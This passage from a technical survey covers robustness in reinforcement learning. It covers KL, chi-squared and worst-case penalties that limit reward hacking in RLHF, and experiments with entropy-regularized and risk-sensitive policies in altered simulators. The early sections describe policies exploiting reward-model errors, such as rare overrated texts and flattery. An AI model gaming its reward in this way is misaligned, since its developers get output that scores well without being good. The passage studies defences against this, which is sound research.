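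Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, but the other scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed.

They then searched for texts that Starling scores too highly. The highest-scoring one was about 2.6 above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under that model was −1,340. Producing it in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. By the limit above, the penalty keeps this text rare unless β is below about 0.002.

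These tests measured the tails of the scores, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that quality eventually falls as training continues, even with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training works.

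### Chi-squared penalties

A stronger penalty can cover some heavy-tailed errors. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so moving the hack further into the tail makes it more expensive. Completing the square gives the matching adversary:

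$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \min_{r'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r-r'] + \frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r-r')\Big\}.$$

The adversary's penalty now depends on the variance of the error on the starting model's responses, instead of the average of the error's exponential. The errors in the example have finite variance, so the guarantee applies to them, but there is no such guarantee when the variance is infinite.

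Variance is also closer to what developers can control, because they fit the reward model to responses from the starting model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the reward model's error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly its root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses, multiplied by a factor that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence. They also show that if rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model, whereas a penalty that includes chi-squared limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β.

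For the trick with a starting probability of 0.01, the optimal policies are:

| Score advantage of the trick | Share of responses, KL penalty | Share of responses, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2β | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 4.6β | 50% | 5.6% |
| 10β | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| 50β | almost 100% | 50.5% |

The same numbers apply if the rare response is actually better. The policy is then slower to adopt that response under a chi-squared penalty than under a KL penalty, so comparing the two penalties at equal β is not neutral.

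An example from Huang and colleagues can be used to compare the KL and chi-squared penalties with β tuned for each. The starting model gives a response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, with rewards 1 and 0, have a probability of 0.005 each, and all other responses have reward 0. A dataset of 100 comparisons has about a 13 percent chance of containing neither rare response, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.1 gives the rare response whose true reward is 0 about 60 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.20, less than the starting model's 0.255, and tuning β raises this to about 0.42 at best. The chi-squared policy averages 0.48 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.25.

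Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training a billion-parameter language model to summarize online posts. They modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the human comparisons without a separate reward model and has an implicit KL penalty. Their version combines the KL and chi-squared penalties. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

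| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference in the first row, which uses the usual setting, is within the standard error. The combined penalty's clear advantage is that it reduces the damage from a poor choice of β or too much training.

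*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar limit to errors that are linear in the reward model's internal features. The worst case for each response is then its score minus a multiple of the distance between its features and those typical of the starting model's responses.

### Penalties on visited states

A chatbot's whole response to one prompt can count as a single action, but in longer tasks, small changes in action probabilities can lead to very different states. As in the two corridors, a penalty on action probabilities gives no protection if the reward model overrates every action in a state equally, even if the starting policy almost never reaches that state.

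Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead penalize the chi-squared divergence between the state-action pairs that the new and starting policies visit. They assume that the proxy reward used in training has a correlation c > 0 with the true reward over the starting policy's visits. If G is the gain in proxy reward over the starting policy and G* the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy, then

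$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{c}\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the true reward improves whenever the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 times the square root of the divergence. The error set contains every true reward with the assumed correlation, so individual errors can be arbitrarily large where the starting policy rarely goes. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on action probabilities can almost never give a general guarantee of this kind.

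They compared the penalties in five environments. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
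| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, where the policy doses insulin and the proxy puts too much weight on its cost, almost all the improvement comes from penalizing visits instead of actions. The choice of divergence matters most in the gridworld. For the chatbot, penalties on visits and actions are the same, and chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

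Laidlaw and colleagues expect the states a policy visits to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. But penalizing differences in visits requires a second network, trained in alternation with the policy, that learns to tell the policy's visits from the reference policy's. This brings back part of explicit adversarial training.

### Worst-case and risk-averse objectives

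Developers can also optimize against a worst-case reward directly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an adversary change the scores of all responses to a prompt by a total of δ. The adversary minimizes the policy's expected reward by subtracting all of δ from the score of the policy's most likely response, so the objective becomes the expected score minus δ times that response's probability. The set of allowed changes does not depend on the starting model, and it treats responses that were common in the reward model's training data as no more reliable than responses that were absent from it.

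Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap in return between the policy and the best policy for the same altered reward. If two responses have scores of 2 and 1 and δ = 2, maximizing the worst-case return gives each response a probability of 0.5, while minimizing the worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.75. They prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as the policy that maximizes worst-case return.

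Wang and colleagues tested the worst-case-return and regret methods on a chat model with half a billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the judge. Each figure below is the highest improvement over the starting model during training, averaged over five runs. The worst-case-return method reached 0.79, below the standard algorithms PPO (1.20) and GRPO (1.27). The best regret method, which increases the adversary's budget as the KL divergence grows, reached 1.43, and a simpler version reached 1.17. Wang and colleagues justify the growing budget with the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

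None of the runs used an explicit KL or chi-squared penalty, so the test does not show whether optimizing for an explicit worst case works better than these penalties. Wang and colleagues also tuned their method with scores from the stronger reward model, but a developer would have no such scores for the true reward.

A risk-averse objective needs a distribution over rewards, for example from several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with the entropic risk across that distribution, with θ = 1/β. Suppose eight of ten models give a suspicious response a score of 4 and the other two give it 0. With β = 1, the adjusted score is 1.54, compared with an average of 3.2. The adjusted score approaches the models' average as β grows and their lowest score as β approaches zero, and both of these limits are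 existing rules for combining scores. A common shortcut, the average minus the sample variance divided by 2β, can fall below every model's score. At β = 0.25 it gives about −2.5, while the entropic risk is 0.40.

Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed distributions, where the exponential average is unstable, but they report no experiments with either measure. In Wang and colleagues' test, averaging several reward models and subtracting a penalty for disagreement reached 1.00, less than PPO with a single reward model. The penalty also doesn't correct an error that all the models share. If they all overrate flattery by the same amount, the adjusted score is too high by that amount.

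## Experiments on entropy-regularized policies in changed environments

In robotics and other control problems, researchers can test robustness directly by training a policy in one simulator and running it in an altered one. The choice of alteration determines what the test measures. A fixed change, such as a heavier body, tests the policy on one alternative model, and random changes measure its average performance over many. The theorems on entropy bonuses concern worst cases, so the closest test is a search for the change that most reduces a given policy's performance.

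Many of these experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. SAC trains a policy network alongside a critic that estimates future rewards plus the entropy bonus.

### Robots with changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with two forms of explicit adversarial training from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019). In both, an adversary learns to interfere with the agent's actions. Under PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability at each step. Under NR-MDP, the simulator executes a weighted average of the two actions at every step.

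The test tasks also came from Tessler and colleagues. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, to move at their normal mass, then evaluated them at a range of other fixed masses. They trained each method with five random seeds and averaged each final policy's return over 30 episodes. Unlike SAC with a low temperature, SAC with a high temperature was at least competitive with both adversarial methods and sometimes better.

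The action adversaries are well suited to this test because making every part of a robot m times as heavy has roughly the same effect on its motion as dividing all its joint forces by m. An NR-MDP adversary with an action weight of 0.1 can oppose the agent at every step and reduce its force to 80 percent, which imitates making the robot 25 percent heavier.

The lower bound for entropy bonuses under changed dynamics, by contrast, does not apply to this test, so it does not explain the robustness that the entropy bonus gave. These simulators are deterministic, so a heavier robot almost never reaches the exact state that the nominal model predicts, and the divergence that defines the uncertainty set is then infinite.

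Both adversarial methods build on DDPG, an older algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, so SAC might have done well only because it is a better algorithm. The poor result for low-temperature SAC is evidence against this, since it differs from the successful version only in its temperature. Eysenbach and Levine also tried to improve the adversarial methods with networks as large as SAC's, a second critic, or five times as much exploration noise. Most of these changes made no significant difference, but with larger networks PR-MDP became the best method on Hopper at high masses. The second critic generally made results worse. They suspect its pessimistic estimates weakened the adversary.

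The comparison would have been fairer if it had included an adversary trained on top of SAC. With five seeds, the standard deviation of the results is uncertain by about a third, so small differences between the methods mean little. The experiment supports the claim that a high temperature can match training against these two adversaries on these tasks, but it doesn't establish that entropy bonuses match adversarial training in general.

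### Obstacles, pushes and a displaced hole

Eysenbach and Levine tested four other changes against ordinary training, without an adversarial method in the comparison:

| Task | Change after training | How they chose the change | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a goal | Three blocks, each 3 cm wide, on the usual route | Fixed | Often gets round the blocks |
| Press a button | Button nearer or farther away | Fixed offsets | Succeeds over a wider range |
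| Push a puck to a goal | Puck jumps sideways after 20 steps | Random direction, several distances | Only the highest temperature withstands large jumps |
| Insert a peg in a hole | Hole moves | Search for the worst position | Still succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |

The peg test is the only one of the four with a worst-case change. For each policy, the search algorithm CMA-ES sampled hole positions and concentrated on those where the policy did worst. With small displacements, both policies succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularized policy succeeded, and at larger displacements neither did. CMA-ES does not always find the worst position, so performance in the true worst case could be slightly worse than these results.

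The task's rules probably contributed to the advantage. An attempt could last 200 steps and ended once the peg was in the hole, so a random policy could keep trying slightly different positions, while a deterministic one might press against the same wrong spot. Randomness helped in the same way when the memoryless agent searched two jars for a cookie. It would help much less in a task where the first miss causes damage.

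The paper's main text and appendix differ on which baseline was used in the puck and button tests. The main text names TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, but the appendix describes SAC with a temperature close to zero (0.00001 for the blocked puck, compared with 0.01 for the regularized policy). If the appendix is right, the comparison isolates the effect of the temperature. The two also differ on what changes in the button test. In the main text the button moves, but according to the appendix only the robot's observation of it shifts, which would make this a test of a faulty sensor.

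Eysenbach and Levine tested whether plain noise would help a policy get around an obstacle as well as entropy regularization does, since almost any randomness might help. They used a two-dimensional navigation task with penalized regions near the start. Adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary policy's actions let it get around a new L-shaped obstacle but also pushed it into the penalized regions. The policy trained with the entropy bonus acted almost deterministically near those regions and became more random once it had passed them. It often avoided the new obstacle without incurring the extra penalty.

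### Altered rewards

For errors in the reward, Eysenbach and Levine could calculate the worst case from the theory's formula instead of searching for it. They trained SAC on four standard control tasks and compared it with SVG-0 and fictitious play. SVG-0 can learn a stochastic policy but has no entropy bonus, and fictitious play trains the agent on an adversarially chosen reward at every update. SAC and SVG-0 both achieved high ordinary returns, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward.

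SAC outperforms SVG-0 almost by definition, because the return under this worst-case reward equals the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, and SVG-0's objective doesn't reward entropy. The comparison with fictitious play is more informative. Fictitious play optimizes against an adversary directly, so its poor result suggests that the surrogate objective was easier to optimize than the adversarial game it replaces.

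Eysenbach and Levine also tried to make policies robust to an uncertainty set that does not come from an entropy bonus. Each problem had five arms and five possible reward functions, and the agent had to do well under the worst of the five. They trained the agent on a new reward, computed so that the entropy-regularized return is a lower bound on the worst case. Over ten problems, the resulting policies achieved on average 91 percent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 percent for choosing arms uniformly and 56 percent for always choosing the arm with the best minimum reward. This method is less simple than an ordinary entropy bonus because it needs the complete list of possible rewards and solves an optimization problem over them.

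### Blocked paths

Action entropy works less well when a large obstacle blocks the main route. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid from one corner to the opposite corner, then altered the grid at random in three ways. In the pushing task, they placed a fixed wall between the puck and the goal. They compared action entropy, state entropy and no regularization, though the state-entropy policies also had a small action-entropy bonus to stabilize training. They evaluated policies from 25 seeds for 200 episodes each.

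| Change after training | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Large wall segments in the grid | State entropy, by a wide margin | Action entropy and ordinary training both much worse |
| Small obstacles scattered over the grid | Action entropy, slightly | State entropy close behind, ordinary training poor |
| Goal in a random place on the grid | State entropy | Action entropy better than ordinary training |
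| Wall in front of the puck | State entropy, by a wide margin | Action entropy usually fails to get round the wall |

Action entropy works well with the scattered obstacles because a small random step is often enough to get round a single blocked cell. Getting round a long wall takes many steps in the same direction, and independent random steps mostly cancel. If each of 100 steps moves the puck 1 mm to the left or right at random, the typical total shift is only 1 cm. State entropy instead favors different routes, as with the two corridors.

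The puck result differs from that of Eysenbach and Levine, whose policy often got around an obstacle with action entropy alone. Their obstacle consisted of small blocks, and they trained with SAC. For this task, Ashlag and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They chose the largest bonus that reduced performance in the unaltered task by less than 5 percent. The size of the obstacle and the strength of the bonus may explain the difference.

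The benefit of state entropy depends on how many rollouts (simulated runs) the algorithm uses for each entropy estimate. With only four rollouts, Ashlag and colleagues could no longer clearly distinguish the results of state entropy from those of action entropy in the blocked pushing task. Performance without the wall barely changed, so testing only in the original simulator would not reveal the problem.

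Measuring the spread of visited states over too few rollouts can even favor a deterministic policy. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this with a grid two cells high and six cells wide. If the algorithm measures the spread within a single rollout, the agent maximizes it by following the longest path through the grid every time. The agent then takes a slower route without learning any alternatives. Measuring the spread over many rollouts rewards the agent for varying its route between them.

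A stronger state-entropy bonus improved success with the wall in place, but the improvement eventually leveled off. The uncertainty set keeps growing with the temperature, so a larger set does not necessarily mean a higher success rate against a particular obstacle.

### Random noise in actions

An entropy bonus can also make an agent keep away from danger, which helps even if the agent no longer acts randomly after training. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Viability of Future Actions* with a grid that contains a cliff. In the open, all four moves are safe, so the policy's entropy can reach log 4 (about 1.39). Beside the cliff, only three are safe, so a policy that avoids the fall can have an entropy of at most log 3 (about 1.10). Each step along the edge can therefore reduce the agent's bonus by up to 0.29 times the temperature. As the temperature rises, the agent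 takes a path farther from the cliff.

The designer must also make the penalty for falling large enough. At a high enough temperature, the bonus for using all four moves outweighs any fixed penalty, and the agent becomes less safe. Massiani and colleagues show that the penalty must grow with the temperature to keep the probability of unsafe actions low.

The experiments tested this effect with SAC on Pendulum and Hopper. Training included no added action noise. In testing, each policy took its mode, the most likely action, with uniformly distributed random noise added. The experiments used 100 episodes to estimate how often policies trained at each temperature avoided failure.

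In the pendulum task, the agent received more reward for leaning closer to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to hold that angle. The agent received a penalty of 90 if it leaned beyond 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. Hopper policies also became more robust at higher temperatures, but they moved more slowly, and some stood still, which avoids falls but fails at the task.

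These deterministic policies are robust because they keep their distance from the failure states. The reward guarantee for entropy bonuses does not explain their robustness, since it applies only to the randomized policy. As with the CVaR policy on the obstacle map, this distance helps if the real danger is close to where the simulator puts it, but not if the simulator leaves the danger out.

### Random noise in observations

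In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, in which small disturbances can quickly grow. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five entropy levels, including zero. They then added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the observations and measured the percentage increase in cost.

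On the Lorenz system, robustness to noisy sensors kept improving as the initial entropy bonus increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it improved up to an intermediate bonus and then worsened, most clearly at the highest level.

The entropy bonus also fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, and PPO optimized the ordinary objective for the rest. The final objective therefore has no entropy term from which to derive an adversary. The early bonus must have affected which policy the algorithm eventually found. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters, but their argument concerns the optimal policy for a fixed temperature, so the two findings are compatible.

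Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found a possible explanation in the policy networks. They multiplied the norms of each network's layers, which gives an upper limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. This product tended to fall as entropy increased on the Lorenz system. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it fell and then rose, as sensitivity to noise did. A smoother policy changes its actions less when an observation is slightly wrong, but a correlation across two systems does not prove that smoothness caused the improvement.

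The robustness measure, the percentage increase in cost under noise, can also favor a poor policy. If noise raises one policy's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 24, the second has the smaller increase (20 percent versus 50 percent) but the higher cost both with and without noise. Random noise is also a milder test than an adversary that can choose the most harmful error in each observation.

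### Queues, markets and planning

Cao and colleagues tested entropy-regularized policies on a queueing network and on market making, where a dealer continually offers prices at which to buy and sell. Under changed dynamics, these policies did better than both a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and an ε-greedy policy, which occasionally picks a random action instead.

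The ε-greedy comparison shows that the benefit did not come from randomness alone. When an ε-greedy policy acts randomly, it is as likely to choose a disastrous action as a good one. An entropy-regularized policy gives more probability to actions with higher estimated values, so it mainly randomizes when several actions look similarly good. The navigation policy had the same advantage over an ordinary policy with added noise.

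Bok, Mirchev and colleagues (2025) combined maximum-entropy training with planning in *Inherently Robust Control Through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout*. During deployment, their method uses a model to simulate ahead from the current state to improve on the trained policy's choice. They report that it worked very well in the vast majority of cases on the Real World Reinforcement Learning benchmark. They also tested it on DeepMind Control tasks altered by more than simple parameter noise, and transferred it from simulation to a real Franka Panda robot arm.

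These results cover a wider range of changes than a single altered mass or obstacle. But planning lets a robot correct its course as it acts, so some of the robustness may come from planning instead of the entropy bonus. Unlike an ordinary trained policy, the method also needs a model and extra computation during deployment.

### A quadrotor that soft actor-critic could not control

An entropy bonus can prevent an agent from learning the original task at all. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) trained SAC and PPO, the latter without an entropy bonus, to make a simulated quadrotor follow a path. SAC quickly learned to fly in a simplified version where the agent controlled only the total thrust and the forward tilt. In a realistic version where the agent set each rotor's speed independently, SAC failed every time, while PPO learned the task.

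SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curve and at controlling a four-legged robot. These comparisons used five random seeds and kept the dynamics the same in training and evaluation. They therefore do not show which trained policy would be more robust, although a policy that cannot fly in simulation is of little use in other environments.

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with a two-decision task. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and every other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy moves to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

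With a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus reverses this preference. For a continuous action, spreading probability evenly over an interval gives an entropy equal to the logarithm of its length, which can be negative:

| State | Reward with the best actions | Length of the interval | Entropy | Reward plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

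With a discount factor of 0.99, the exact entropy-regularized policy moves to the good state only about 43 percent of the time. SAC did worse in practice. Almost every run ended with a reward of −1 because its policy has a single peak, which settled on the actions that lead to the bad state. PPO learned to choose the good state.

In this example, only a tenth of the actions are acceptable in the good state, so the entropy bonus can outweigh a reward difference of up to log 10 (about 2.30) times the temperature. The actual difference is 2, so the bad state is preferable at any temperature above about 0.87. Lowering the temperature would solve this problem, but the same reversal would occur with a small enough reward difference.

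The effect grows with the number of controls that require precision. Suppose each of a quadrotor's four rotor speeds must stay within a tenth of its range. The policy then has 4 log 10, or 9.21, less entropy per step than in a state where any action is equally acceptable. At the temperature of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used, this reduces the agent's bonus by 1.84 per step. Their reward subtracts five times the quadrotor's distance from its target, so the bonus can offset an error of about 0.37 distance units at every step. With two such controls, it can offset half as much. This simplified calculation suggests why the realistic version was harder for SAC.

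Zhang and colleagues checked whether the same thing happened in the simulated vehicles by training a second critic on SAC's data to estimate rewards without the entropy bonus. When the fast vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic gave a higher value to steering back, while SAC's own critic gave a higher value to an action that took the vehicle farther away. At a critical point in the quadrotor's flight, SAC produced too little upward thrust, although the critic without the bonus gave higher values to better actions.

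SAC and PPO differ in more than the entropy bonus, so comparing them alone cannot establish that the bonus caused SAC's errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified SAC to use the second critic whenever the two critics disagreed strongly. This corrected most of the errors in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which is stronger evidence that the bonus caused them. Zhang and colleagues do not propose the modified version as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics thoroughly is unrealistic when there are many possible actions. Automatically tuning a single temperature for all states helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still did not surpass PPO.

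They also proved that this problem can occur even after training has fully converged. By adding suitable states to any task, they can make the entropy-regularized policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task without changing the best achievable return. The proof rules out longer training as a general solution, but it does not show how often such states occur in practice.

The bonus did help in three other tasks. SAC did better than PPO at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and controlling Hopper. In the wall task, PPO moved toward the goal, got stuck in front of the wall and gradually stopped exploring, while SAC kept trying other actions and found a way round. Hopper was also used in the changed-mass comparison, so SAC's high return there may partly reflect better learning in the original environment, as well as robustness to a different mass.

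Ashlag and colleagues chose the strongest bonus that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 percent. This rule would avoid a failure like the quadrotor's. But where the task demands precision, the rule may allow only a very low temperature, and low temperatures gave little protection in the tests with changed masses and a displaced puck.

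## Experiments on risk-sensitive policies in changed environments

Tests of risk-sensitive policies seldom change the environment after training, and most measure how often a policy leads to bad outcomes in the original environment. Such a test can show that an algorithm optimizes its risk measure, but not that the policy is robust to model error, because the training and test environments are the same.

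### Risky regions the agent already knows

Granados and Pacheco tested their entropic-risk algorithm on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. They rewarded the robots equally for moving left or right, but added random noise to the reward on one side. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. If a Swimmer spent 1,000 steps in the noisy region, its average return would be unchanged, but the noise alone would give the return a standard deviation of about 316.

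Over ten random seeds, the algorithm's policies spent little time in the noisy regions. Their average returns were comparable to those of two algorithms that penalize variability in other ways, and higher on every task than those of R-AC, an earlier entropic-risk algorithm.

The noise was the same in training and evaluation, so the agent could learn which region was dangerous. By duality, avoiding that region would also protect the agent if the designer had overestimated the reward there. When the reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the entropic adversary lowers its mean by θσ², and the agent's score falls by θσ²/2 per step after the penalty on the adversary is included. In a similar test, where the robot balanced a pole, σ and θ were both 1, so the adversary lowers the mean reward by 1 at every step in the noisy region. Granados and Pacheco did not test an overestimated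 reward, and avoiding the region would not help with a heavier pole.

They cite earlier work in which R-AC produced policies robust to changes in the model. On their pole task, however, R-AC had numerical problems and learned poor policies, whether they set it to avoid or seek risk.

Rigter and colleagues' tests of CVaR planning, described earlier, also had no model error. Rigter later called the agent's exact knowledge of the decision process a strong assumption.

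### Moved obstacles and shifted data

In the obstacle-map test described earlier, Chow and colleagues moved some obstacles by one cell. The policy optimized for expected cost then failed in over 30 percent of runs, while the CVaR policy failed in about 1 percent.

These rates are less certain than 400 independent runs would make them, because the runs used only 20 altered maps, with 20 runs on each. All the failures of the expected-cost policy could have come from just seven maps. The experiment did not include an explicit adversary or a simpler precaution for comparison. For example, enlarging every obstacle by one cell before planning would have covered every shift in the test, though it might have closed some narrow gaps.

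Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, applied entropic risk to planning problems from operations research. They derived a version of SAC for entropic risk with discrete actions and tested it on data with a different distribution from the training data. They report that it did better than ordinary SAC and two other approaches to robustness, without losing performance on the training distribution. The entropic guarantee covers such a shift if it only changes how often familiar events occur, so new physics that produces unfamiliar events is a harder test.

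### Training on the worst simulators

A risk measure responds to uncertainty about the model, as well as to chance within it, if training draws the simulator at random.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a training method. It draws physical parameters such as mass and friction from a distribution, runs the policy in each resulting simulator, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction of the runs, such as the worst tenth. This is the CVaR policy gradient with the choice of simulator treated as random too. Because the method selects runs rather than simulators, it can pick an unlucky run in an easy simulator. In deterministic simulators, though, most of the variation comes from the physical parameters, and the rest comes from the starting state and the policy's own randomness.

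Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with torsos of different mass. Ordinary policies trained at one mass often failed at others, while the EPOpt policy worked across the range. In another test, they fixed the mass during training and varied only other parameters, such as friction and joint damping. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as well as one trained on varied masses.

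Duality does not explain that last result, because reweighting runs with a normal torso cannot produce runs with a heavy one. A policy that can handle varied friction probably moves in a way that also tolerates extra weight. This tolerance is useful, but the designer cannot calculate in advance how far it extends.

### Risk over a posterior

EPOpt needs a distribution over simulators, which a designer can estimate from data. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses a posterior, which is a prior distribution updated with observed data. It applies an inner risk measure to the randomness within each model and an outer one to the uncertainty about which model is true.

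For example, suppose a floor is equally likely to be carpet or ice. The robot falls with probability 0.1 on carpet and 0.3 on ice, and a fall costs 10. The average cost is 2. CVaR at level 0.5 across the two floors, with an ordinary average on each floor, gives 3, the expected cost on ice. CVaR at level 0.2 on each floor, with an ordinary average across the floors, gives 7.5. A designer who is worried about ice but can accept bad luck on a given floor would use only the CVaR across floors.

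Han and colleagues apply both measures again at every step. This gives them a Bellman equation, but it also lets the adversary change the floor between steps. Suppose the robot crosses a slope, where the penalty is 3 on ice and 1 on carpet, and then a narrow turn, where carpet catches its foot, so the penalty is 3 on carpet and 1 on ice. The total penalty is 4 on either floor. With an outer CVaR at level 0.5 at each step, the total becomes 6, because the adversary chooses ice for the slope and carpet for the turn. Rigter instead applies CVaR once, to the total return, so the floor stays the same throughout the run.

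In Han and colleagues' method, the data come from the training environment. As training continues, the posterior concentrates on that environment, the outer measure has less effect, and the policy approaches the best one for that environment. They suggest stopping early to keep some of the caution. But the remaining uncertainty then reflects how little the agent has practised, and simulated data contain no information about how the simulator differs from the real floor. The method makes more sense when the agent keeps learning during deployment, which they also propose.

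They use an inventory problem to compare the policies that different objectives produce. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. Placing an order costs 3, each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2.

| Objective | Reorder when stock is at or below | Restock to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | 8 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
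| Worst case over a KL set | 4 | 7 |

Optimizing CVaR affects when the agent reorders but not how much stock it aims for, while optimizing the worst case over a KL set affects both. The policies differ because their uncertainty sets differ. Han and colleagues interpret the result as the difference between risk sensitivity and robustness, which is too strong. They apply CVaR at every step, so by Osogami's equivalence their CVaR policies are also robust policies, for uncertainty sets in which any level of demand can be up to two or five times as likely.

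Han and colleagues also compared learning speed over 2,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. Their method reached the best policy for the training environment, while two worst-case methods did not. This does not show that the worst-case methods are less robust, because they optimize for other environments. Han and colleagues also report advantages for their method in robustness and in hedging financial options.

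Rigter worked on a related problem, offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model from a fixed dataset and trains a policy in that model. Running the policy in the actual environment therefore always tests how well it handles model error. One of his algorithms, RAMBO, adapts Pinto and colleagues' method by training the model itself as the adversary, so that it makes pessimistic predictions for actions outside the data. Another uses a risk-sensitive objective to keep the policy away from such actions.

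### Adversaries that push

Pinto and colleagues tested policies trained against an adversary by changing the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor after training. They also trained a new adversary against each finished policy, which comes closer to a worst case than a fixed change does. The policies trained against an adversary were generally more robust than those from ordinary training. The experiments did not include a risk-sensitive method.

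### An adversary with one setting

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give the adversary a KL budget ε at each state and action. The dual form for a fixed KL budget reduces the adversary's problem to finding one number, η, for each state and action. They train a network to predict η, which plays the same role as θ in entropic risk.

Their simulators are deterministic, so a single one would give the adversary nothing to reweight. They therefore use a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and assign simulator k the weight

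$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where ρ_k is its prior weight and h_k is the average value the critic gives to the states that the simulator reaches in one step. Simulators that lead to worse states get more weight, and β is chosen so that the weights stay within another KL budget. The agent then trains on next states from the weighted collection, with the tilt by η on top.

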